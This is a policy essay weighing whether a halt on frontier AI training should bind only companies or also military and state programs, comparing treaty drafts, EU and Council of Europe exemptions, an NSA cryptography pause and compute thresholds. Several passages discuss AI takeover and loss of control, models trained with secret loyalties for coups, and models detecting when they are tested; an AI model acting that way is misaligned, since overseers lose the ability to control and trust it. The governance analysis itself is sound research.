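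In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The labs would be the parties to this agreement, so even if all of them joined, it would not bind a government that trained its own model. Lifland and colleagues' plan would require American companies by law to use all their computing capacity for outside customers, but it would not bind such a government either.

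*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, calls for pacing tools but does not propose a limit. It does not specify whether governments would use the tools on their own data centers.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would be an agreement among nations. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants them to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to pursue the idea during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Human oversight could apply to weapons as well as chatbots, but this list does not settle whether armed forces would have to comply. If the compact becomes a treaty, a promise without exceptions would bind armies, whereas a political declaration would leave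 each government to decide for itself.

### The proposals compared

| Date | Proposal | Who would have to comply | Does it reach military programs? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Global compute cap treaty (Miotti and co-author) | States | Yes, by name | None for defense |
| 2024 | PauseAI's treaty | All UN member states | Yes, because treaties bind armies | Narrow models; general models with guaranteed safety |
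| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement (Future of Life Institute) | Not specified | Yes, on a natural reading | None until science and the public support development |
| November 2025 | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | States | Yes, through general wording | Small runs; approved medium-sized runs; safe, application-specific AI |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* (AI company employees) | Nobody yet | Open | No limit proposed |
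| September 2026 | US bill (Sanders and Casar) | Any "person or entity" | Contractors, yes; federal agencies, doubtful | Advanced AI may resume under new federal rules |
| November 2026 | Limits agreed among labs (Altman and Brockman) | Participating labs | Not a government's own program | Labs with adequate safeguards may pass a limit |
| November 2026 | Manchester Compact (UK government) | States | Open | To be negotiated |

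The exceptions in the treaty drafts depend on a model's size, type or safety, not on whether the military owns the computer used to train it. Some writers on AI governance deliberately exclude armed forces, as in a proposal for international certification of civilian AI, but that proposal would regulate AI rather than halt it. The company-only proposals don't cover state programs, because governments are not among the parties.

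## The case for binding only commercial developers

A commercial-only halt would cover the organizations that train nearly all frontier models. Companies already answer to regulators, and inspecting them exposes fewer state secrets than inspecting armed forces. Governments might also agree to such a halt years before they accepted one that covered their own militaries.

American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the US government about $3 billion, according to estimates that Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) cite in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) gives an estimate of $4.6 billion for worldwide military spending on AI that year, about a tenth of the American private total. Companies therefore led by a very wide margin, although military spending doubled in 2023 and outsiders cannot count secret budgets.

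Limits on companies would also slow the armed forces that rely on them. Russia's armed forces, for example, depend on open civilian models from other countries, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*.

Governments also have laws and staff for supervising companies. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models trained on more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares this to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

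### A partial halt soon or a full halt later

Suppose an all-inclusive halt would stop all dangerous training, while a commercial-only halt would leave a share *s* of it untouched. If *p* is the probability that states sign each version, the commercial-only halt prevents more dangerous training on average when:

*p*<sub>commercial</sub> × (1 − *s*) > *p*<sub>inclusive</sub>

If the exemption left a fifth of the dangerous training in place, a commercial-only halt would need to be just over 1.25 times as likely to succeed as one that also covered state programs, or more than five times as likely if the exemption left four fifths. Exempt programs probably account for a small share of that training today, but their share would grow if governments took over the work that companies had to stop.

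Nuclear testing offers a precedent for accepting a narrower agreement in order to get one sooner. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could not agree on inspections for a comprehensive test ban, so they banned tests everywhere except underground and settled the text in less than two weeks. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force. The partial ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

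### International certification of civilian AI

Trager's group, twelve researchers from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, developed the most detailed plan for regulating civilian AI separately. Their plan would license AI development rather than halt it, but the same system could enforce a halt. They note that a strict cap on training compute could help manage the risks of very large models.

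They count all AI as civilian except AI "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. A national laboratory's climate model would therefore be civilian even though a government built it.

Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because companies lead the field, governments were already discussing civilian rules in 2023, and arms control is slow and often fails. They do not consider military AI safe, and they write that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities and that military rivalry can be much fiercer than competition among firms. They want states to work on military rules in parallel, without delaying civilian rules. Experience with civilian monitoring could later help inspectors of military AI.

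The plan could begin with a few countries. In a shorter account, Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, write that even a "very partial" consensus would be enough to start. The first members would create an International AI Organization, which would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country might have to license:

- frontier models above a compute threshold, for example 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP;
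- companies that use more than a set amount of compute for training;
- data centers above a set size, for example 1,000 specialized chips.

Data center operators would have to account for their chips, refuse unlicensed projects and report customers who were training frontier models.

Trade would give countries a reason to comply. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and they could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Harack (2024) distinguishes two versions in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. In the basic version, each state chooses whether to impose the restrictions, while in the strong version, a state must write them into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, which each state would rather leave to others. If the restrictions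 were already law, states would instead need to make an effort to avoid punishing the violator. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strong version would be harder to launch and that the departure of a few major markets could weaken it.

Supporters of binding only commercial developers use civil aviation as their main model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight, and American regulators can ban the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short. Governments negotiated the founding convention in about a month in 1944. Accidents worldwide fell from 41 that year to 23 in 2019, even though there were far more passengers. Better aircraft surely explain much of the improvement.

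The aviation convention exempts military aircraft, and civil flying became safer anyway. The same exemption may not work for AI. Making airliners safer doesn't depend on restricting military aircraft, but a military frontier model could be exactly the kind of system a halt is meant to prevent.

Trade restrictions also work better on companies than on armies, because a company needs customers, while an army can use a model without ever selling it. Enforcement would still be difficult for companies. A car importer might have to prove which AI model had helped write the car's software, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

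### What inspectors would learn

Under the certification plan, national regulators would inspect companies in their own countries, and the international organization would check the regulators. Trager and colleagues call national regulators a "firewall" against leaks. They give the example of a discovery that makes training ten times as efficient, which could reach competitors and hostile governments if it were shared with an international regulator.

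A related proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would eventually let international auditors into data centers. It recommends pilot projects first, to develop inspection methods that don't spread sensitive information. If protecting secrets is already hard in commercial data centers, it will be harder on military bases. A halt that bound only commercial developers would not require inspectors on those bases.

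The firewall protects secrets but gives rivals less evidence. Hans Blix, when he headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared inspections to elevator inspections and observed that a certificate from the building's owner might be less credible. The United States and China would probably want more than each other's word about their companies. A commercial-only halt could allow foreign inspectors into company data centers and still keep them out of military ones.

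### How existing law excludes defense

Negotiators could draw on an existing exemption. The EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not the kind of entity involved, so it covers a company that builds a targeting system only for an army but not a health ministry that uses AI to diagnose patients.

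According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, a developer that markets a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, although the army's own use stays exempt. If someone uses a military system for policing or disaster relief, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. A company therefore cannot avoid the Act simply by finding a military customer.

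The boundary is less clear for national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points to tension with EU case law and to the difficulty of separating national security from public security, which the Act covers. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain required telecom companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies, even though the stated purpose was national security.

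The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, does not require states to apply its AI convention to activities that protect their national security (Article 3). Those activities are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the provision a "blanket exemption". Article 3 also excludes national defense outright. According to the EU proposal published by EU Monitor, that exclusion follows from the organization's founding statute, so it reflects the Council's limited mandate more than a judgment about military AI.

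The convention also covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended purposes go beyond national security, according to the Council of Europe's official explanatory report (2024). An intelligence agency could use a language model without following the convention, but a tax office using the same model would have to comply.

Similar exclusions recur among the twenty jurisdictions surveyed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The survey also reports that governments often do not publish military AI rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

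These laws are a weaker precedent for a training halt than they appear. They mostly concern the sale and use of AI, and the convention excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. A regulator can wait to see how people use a system, but officials enforcing a halt must classify a training run before it starts, when the same model could end up planning air strikes or answering tax questions. If an army trains a model under an exemption and later releases it to the public, it is too late for the halt to prevent the training.

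### The NSA's request to AI companies

The closest real case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and bank transfers. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government in 2026 that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They believed they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, though they had not done so.

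On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters later reported that Google had paused too. Its sources said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

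OpenAI and Anthropic replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They confirmed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some internet encryption. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

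The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is now considering lasting rules that could require security clearances for sensitive research and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency would also get a first look at significant findings. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts argue such controls would harm national security. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

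The request resembles a commercial-only halt because it restricted companies while letting work continue under an intelligence agency's supervision. It suggests that a government can get a few companies to stop quickly, without a new law or foreign inspectors. But it covered only one research subject in one country and did not limit training. American officials may regard the small team as a precaution, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the NSA was keeping a powerful code-breaking tool for itself.

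### Relabeling and contractors

Under a commercial-only halt, a company that wanted to keep training could look for a military customer. It might call a general-purpose model a defense project, or transfer its engineers and chips to a contractor. International law treats work done on a ministry's instructions as the state's own, so the government could then claim the exemption for that work.

Careful drafting could make this less attractive. If the treaty copied the EU's word "exclusively", any model with a civilian purpose would stay under the halt. Negotiators could also bar companies from selling a model trained under the exemption or building commercial products with it. The government would then have to pay for all of the training. The trade restrictions in Trager and colleagues' plan could also keep products based on the model out of foreign markets.

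A stricter treaty could bind companies regardless of who their customer was and exempt only government employees using government computers. Governments could then no longer use contractors to train models during the halt, and would need time to recruit their own teams.

These rules would work well against a company seeking profit but would do much less to stop a government willing to pay for a model for its own use. Such a government could hire the engineers directly or nationalize a laboratory. Engineers could also take what they learned back to a commercial employer, and inspectors with no access to the military project would struggle to prove it. The remaining danger would depend on how many governments tried this and how far they got.

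### What counts as commercial

The United States and China would also have to agree on which developers are commercial. Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military developers. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, the government tries to remove barriers between civilian technology and the armed forces. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to assist with intelligence work. The state also holds small stakes with special rights in units of some private technology companies, including ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A private firm could therefore do military work without a contract that outsiders could find.

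Different definitions would bind different developers:

| Training project | Bind private companies only | Exempt exclusively military or security work (EU wording) | Exempt AI built under state authority for sensitive purposes (Trager and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned China Telecom trains a model for general use | Exempt | Bound | Bound |
| A private company trains a model solely for a defense ministry | Bound | Exempt | Probably exempt |
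| A private company trains a model for both the public and the army | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| A national laboratory trains a model for climate research | Exempt | Bound | Bound |

A test based on ownership would let China move frontier training to state-owned companies without breaking the treaty. The other two definitions avoid this, but they require someone to establish a model's purpose. If inspectors cannot enter the site, they have to accept the government's description of that purpose.

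Commercial developers are also hard to separate from the state in the United States. The US government has owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel since 2025, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably question whether OpenAI, which has agreements with the Pentagon, is a purely commercial developer.

A treaty could avoid this problem by exempting specific sites instead of organizations. Each government would declare the military data centers it wanted to exempt, and the halt would apply to all others, whoever owned them. China Telecom's data centers would then fall under the halt unless China listed them. But governments would have to reveal where they kept their military computers, which a commercial-only halt would not require. The treaty would also need to limit the total capacity of the listed sites, or a government could exempt as many data centers as it liked.

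## The case for binding government and military programs too

The main reason to prefer an all-inclusive halt is that a model nobody can control could be as dangerous in an army's data center as in a company's. Supporters of a commercial-only halt want to stop as much dangerous training as states will agree to, but people who fear losing control of AI worry more about whether any project remains free to build such a model.

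### Why ownership may not matter

Scher and colleagues distinguish AI that people misuse from AI that acts against human wishes. They think humanity would probably survive misuse such as cyberattacks, new biological weapons or mass surveillance. But a system that pursued its own goals and was capable enough to take power might leave people no chance to recover.

A defense ministry would face the same technical problem as a company, because nobody can reliably predict from a model's parameters how it will act in a new situation. Automated training sets hundreds of billions of these parameters or more, so developers do not write the model's behavior line by line.

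The argument for covering governments has four premises:

1. Training beyond the limit could produce a system that its developers cannot control.
2. The chance of this depends on training methods and safeguards, whoever owns the computers.
3. The harm would reach people everywhere, including those whose governments had stopped.
4. One failure could be permanent.

If all four are true, a halt must stop every project that could build such a system. The MIRI Technical Governance Team writes, "If anyone builds it, everyone is at risk." The team is discussing countries that stay outside a treaty, but the reasoning also applies to an exempt program inside one.

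Suppose three companies each have a 3 percent chance of losing control of a system they train, and two government programs, working in a hurry, each have a 6 percent chance. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97<sup>3</sup> × 0.94<sup>2</sup>, or about 19 percent. Stopping only the companies would lower that chance to 1 − 0.94<sup>2</sup>, or about 12 percent. These numbers are invented, and government programs probably account for a much smaller share of the danger today.

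The premises are less convincing to people with other fears:

| Premise | Loss of control | Misuse by terrorists or criminals | A rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model is dangerous in itself | Yes | Only if they can get the model | Only if the rival gets the model |
| The owner makes no difference | Yes, with equal safeguards | No | No |
| The harm could reach states that stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
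| One failure could be permanent | Yes | Rarely, though an engineered pandemic might be | Possibly |

A state exemption is less worrying to someone who mainly fears terrorists or criminals. Two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last declared stocks of smallpox virus, and most people worry less about this than they would if many companies sold the virus.

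But governments also fail to keep dangerous technology secure. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals. AI models would be easy to copy. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett adds that a government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to other states that no copy remained.

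People who mainly fear a rival country have the strongest reason to want a halt to cover that rival's armed forces and exempt their own country's.

### Secrecy, haste and weapons

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because some owners work more carefully than others. Military programs could be more dangerous than commercial ones if secrecy kept critics out, leaders rushed the work, or the AI had access to weapons.

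In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues against training AGI (AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) in secret. He expects that only a few dozen people in a secret project would be responsible for checking whether its models were trustworthy. He also expects that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and that they would avoid consulting many outside experts for fear of leaks. His example is a company working with the White House, but a military project would probably admit even fewer outsiders.

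Secrecy may also fail against the people it is meant to keep out. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but Soviet spies still found out about it.

In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also said the department now treats barriers such as "test and evaluation" as operational risks. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this approach rewards fast adoption over reliability. These statements are mostly about using finished models, so they are only indirect evidence of how hastily the Pentagon would train one.

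The memorandum connects AI directly to weapons. The Department of War says its project on AI agents ranges from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps by which armed forces find and strike a target. Unlike an office chatbot, a military system that misbehaved might already have access to something dangerous.

Military ownership could make some projects safer. Armed forces have guarded buildings, vetted staff and long experience of handling nuclear weapons, and an isolated network would be harder for a model to escape than a company's servers. These advantages would justify an exemption only if they reduced the danger to a level acceptable to everyone else.

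### AI-enabled coups

A government that fully controls its AI could still use it to escape control by its citizens. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize a state using AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

Rulers today depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. AI systems that replaced them might obey one person. A coup would not require automating a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Developers could also train a model to be secretly loyal to someone, then supply it to the armed forces. A few officials with sole access to the best hacking AI could also use it to take over military robots deployed by others.

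If many groups had similar AI, they could keep one another in check. Forethought thinks the danger is significantly higher when one project is far ahead. A halt that covered only companies could create such a lead by law, because company models would stop improving while an exempt government program continued. The people running that program might also command soldiers and police.

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence to include AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. If the ban did not cover federal agencies, the executive branch could be the only body in the country allowed to build such a system.

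A halt would also give governments new powers that they could abuse, such as tracking researchers and controlling data centers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but they think the current path is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is much weaker if governments are exempt, because officials would then have the new powers and could also build superintelligence.

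Company executives could also attempt a coup, and Forethought considers them the people most likely to give AI systems secret loyalties. A halt that covered only commercial programs would reduce that danger. Forethought advises against a single centralized project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and supporters of an exemption could argue that an exempt government project meets this condition.

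Some critics think that efforts to prevent coups could backfire by making an AI takeover more likely. If a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, a measure that cut the chance of a human takeover by five percentage points but raised the chance of an AI takeover by one point would do more harm than good. This is a serious objection to sharing powerful models with more people as a check on leaders. It applies less to a halt that covers all programs, which should reduce both dangers as long as states join it.

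The two dangers may also be connected. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could exploit this to take power for itself. Another participant suggests, more cynically, that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies at AI companies or speed up the race with China.

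### How a government could stop its own agencies

A treaty can require a state to stop its armed forces from training AI, but the state's own officials would have to enforce this. In the United States, they would need a law that clearly covers the armed forces. After *Return Mail*, a ban on any "person" would probably not be enough, so Congress should name the armed forces, intelligence agencies, national laboratories and their contractors in the law, and say that it covers classified programs.

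A presidential order or a Pentagon policy would give less protection. A president can revoke an order, and Hegseth's memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

American law has reached secret weapons work before. In 1989 federal agents looking for environmental crimes raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The Energy Department, which owned the plant, faced no criminal charges.

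Deciding who could order an agency to stop is harder. Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet-level AI agency, but its head would have the same rank as the secretary of defense, and both would work for the president. The Justice Department has long held that executive agencies generally cannot sue each other because they answer to the same president. The new agency would need its own inspectors with security clearances and the legal power to shut down a training run immediately. Congress could allow only the president to reverse such an order, and require the president to do so in writing and notify Congress within days.

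Even a president's order may not make every government agency comply. Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin weapons in 1970, but Senate investigators learned in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison.

Congress could also refuse to pay for training runs above the limit. Officials who knowingly spend money without congressional approval can go to prison, although prosecutors have apparently never charged anyone for it. Secret budgets weaken this control. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases for signs of terrorism, but parts of it continued at the NSA.

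Recent bills would increase oversight of military AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban AI control of nuclear launches and require some notifications within five days, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). But officials could put important details in classified annexes. This bill and Senator Adam Schiff's, which covers autonomous weapons, focus on how the Pentagon uses AI. A halt would also require lawmakers to learn about training runs before they began.

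In China, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Xi could order them to stop training a model, but no independent court or legislature could make him do so. Other states would have to rely on inspections and their own intelligence.

### Whistleblowers, secrecy and the courts

People inside a secret program would often be the first to know that it had broken the halt. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. Outsiders noticed a similar sign in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin about a possible atomic bomb after American and British research on fission disappeared from scientific journals.

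American intelligence employees can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can pass it to Congress. Federal law forbids punishing them for lawful reports, including by revoking their security clearances. But officials can dispute what counts as urgent. In 2019 the acting intelligence chief withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's leader for several weeks, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify under the law. Congress could prevent such disputes by defining any suspected breach of the halt as an urgent concern.

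Military staff and contractors would need equally clear protection. According to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*, Schiff's bill includes protections for whistleblowers and requires detailed records of military decisions. The MIRI draft would go further by offering asylum to people who expose violations. An American who gave classified facts to foreign inspectors could still go to prison unless Congress authorized such reports. Congress could allow a report giving only a site's location, its number of chips and the size of the training run.

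No international court could send officers to close a military data center, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. National courts have more power over their own governments. In 1952, during the Korean War, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had unlawfully seized the country's steel mills, and Truman gave them back.

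The steel mills were public knowledge, but secret programs can be harder to challenge in court. Workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued in 1994 over the alleged illegal burning of toxic waste. The Air Force argued that the evidence would reveal state secrets, and the courts dismissed the case. President Clinton also exempted the base from disclosing classified information under waste laws. To avoid this, a halt law could let judges with access to the evidence hear cases in private. It could also forbid presidential exemptions for training runs above the limit, though it would still depend on the government's willingness to obey the judges.

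### When a government trusts its own program

A government might agree that military AI is dangerous in general but believe that its own program is the safe one, or even that it must build superintelligence before a reckless rival does. Kokotajlo once held a similar view about AGI, but the AI Futures Project essay explains why he changed his mind. He now thinks that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse such power, and that those in charge would have strong motives to believe their system was safe.

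Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, but they could use known physics to calculate that it would not. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire during training. A government could invite thousands of outside researchers to test its model, as Kokotajlo recommends for companies, but a military program that did this could not stay secret.

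If every government exempts its own trusted program, the programs that other governments fear will be exempt too. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely may accept that, especially if it expects to stay ahead. The argument for including military programs is therefore most persuasive to governments that fear losing control of their own AI at least as much as they fear a rival's.

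## The case for covering states but permitting some uses

A government that worries less about losing control of its own AI might still accept a halt that let its armed forces keep most of the AI they already use. Under this compromise, nobody, including armies and their contractors, may train a new frontier model. Armed forces may keep running existing models and build narrow ones.

The main attraction of permitting some uses is that armed forces could keep the models they already have and would forgo only those that companies had not yet trained. The 2023 treaty draft by Miotti and a co-author, by contrast, would forbid armed forces to possess most leading models. Replacing Claude alone took the Pentagon about seven months, and giving up every such model would be far harder.

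The rule also applies to something inspectors can measure. They would count the operations in a training run, without first deciding whether the developer was commercial or its purpose defensive. Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals and went on testing smaller devices. But they argued for years about how accurately each could measure the other's explosions, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better methods.

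The MIRI draft names no military exceptions, but it would still let armed forces use AI in many ways. These could range, roughly in order of increasing risk, from running a purchased chatbot to searching software for flaws.

### Running existing models

The draft does not restrict inference, and for many models a ban would be unenforceable because any army can download them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the best downloadable model for cyber work was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

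The army would not need much hardware either. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold one of the leading open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cautions that being able to run someone else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train or adapt one. That is true of frontier training, but ChatBIT showed that light adaptation takes very little computing.

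A treaty could still limit which models armed forces run in declared data centers. Negotiators could list the digital fingerprint of every permitted model, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. It would then be a breach to run a model whose fingerprint was not on the list, or to secretly train models on chips declared to be running inference.

Heavier inference is harder to limit. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that would otherwise need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the developer uses enough compute for inference. The figures are illustrative, but they imply that an army could improve a frozen model by giving it more chips. The philosopher Toby Ord goes further and estimates that reinforcement learning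 needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gains from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this comparison are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given ability falls quickly.

Negotiators could cap the number of chips working on a single task. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor. A breach would look like thousands of chips working for weeks on one problem, although a busy office chatbot might use as many chips.

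### Connecting models to tools and weapons

A model becomes more dangerous with scaffolding, which is software that lets it run programs, keep a memory and respond to the results of its own actions. Ansari argues that an agent's abilities can depend on the scaffolding as much as on the model.

Scaffolding leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so adding it is not training. The imaginary ministry could connect its purchased model to drones on the first day of the halt. The MIRI draft would restrict some research into better inference methods, which might stop the ministry from inventing a new kind of agent but not from using a known one.

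Limits at this level have to apply to how AI is used. A treaty could require a person to approve each strike, or extend the existing US-China understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons. As a first step toward a halt, MIRI suggests that the two countries promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Breaches of rules on how states use AI would be hard to prove. Even if a cyberattack spread faster than any human team could direct it, its victims would struggle to establish who launched it, let alone which model was involved. Outsiders might not notice if an army removed the human approval step from a drone's software. Negotiators would probably do better to put such rules in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over a drone did not endanger the halt.

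### Post-training on secret data

The draft forbids post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and released many of them for download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, so they try to prevent large modifications instead.

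Post-training is now a major source of AI progress. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its improvements came from post-training, mainly from more reinforcement learning. A halt that stopped only pre-training would not have prevented any of that progress.

Teaching a model secret facts is much cheaper. Fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, follows the same rule of thumb as the ChatBIT calculation. Reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, according to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), because the model must first generate the answers it learns from. Suppose an intelligence office fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on a million secret documents of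 2,000 tokens each. The computation would take:

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

That is about an eighth of the amount at which the draft requires approval. Sixteen H100s could finish it in less than a day.

Two published projects show what larger post-training runs need. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of a model with 32 billion parameters. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a larger project, INTELLECT-3, in which the American company Prime Intellect post-trained an open Chinese model with 106 billion parameters. The estimates below convert the projects' chip use into operations by assuming, as Epoch AI does, that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed.

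| Post-training run | Hardware and time | Approximate FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a million secret documents | 16 H100s, 21 hours | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No approval needed |
| Reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model | 256 H100s, 44 hours | 2 to 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No approval needed |
| INTELLECT-3 | 512 H200s, two months | 1.3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Forbidden |
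| The imaginary ministry's run | Not specified | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Forbidden |

The post-training limit is therefore well placed, since it allows ordinary adaptation but restricts large efforts to make a model more capable. Raising it to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for defensive work would be a bigger concession than it sounds, because an army could then do a run two to eight times the size of INTELLECT-3's.

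These figures also ease a conflict over secrecy. For any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the draft requires a state to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data. Few intelligence agencies would agree to that. But an agency that mainly wants a model trained on its own files can usually stay below that threshold and avoid showing anyone the data.

A ministry might break the rule by splitting one large run into several small ones, each starting from the model the last one produced. The draft needs an explicit rule for adding these runs together, which it currently lacks. The ministry might also declare that the answers generated during reinforcement learning are ordinary inference.

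The amount of compute used could reveal a breach. With 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the imaginary ministry could fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 160 million documents of 2,000 tokens each, so inspectors would have good reason to ask whether it was doing something else. They could also test the finished model for new abilities that the declared training didn't explain. Scher (2026) proposes this method for AI developers generally in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He warns that such tests can justify an investigation but cannot prove a violation, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

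### Can a narrow model stay narrow?

Armed forces want models that read radar images, steer drones or predict when an engine will fail. The MIRI draft explicitly permits research on specific applications if it does not advance general abilities. The ministry's radar model would still need approval because of its size.

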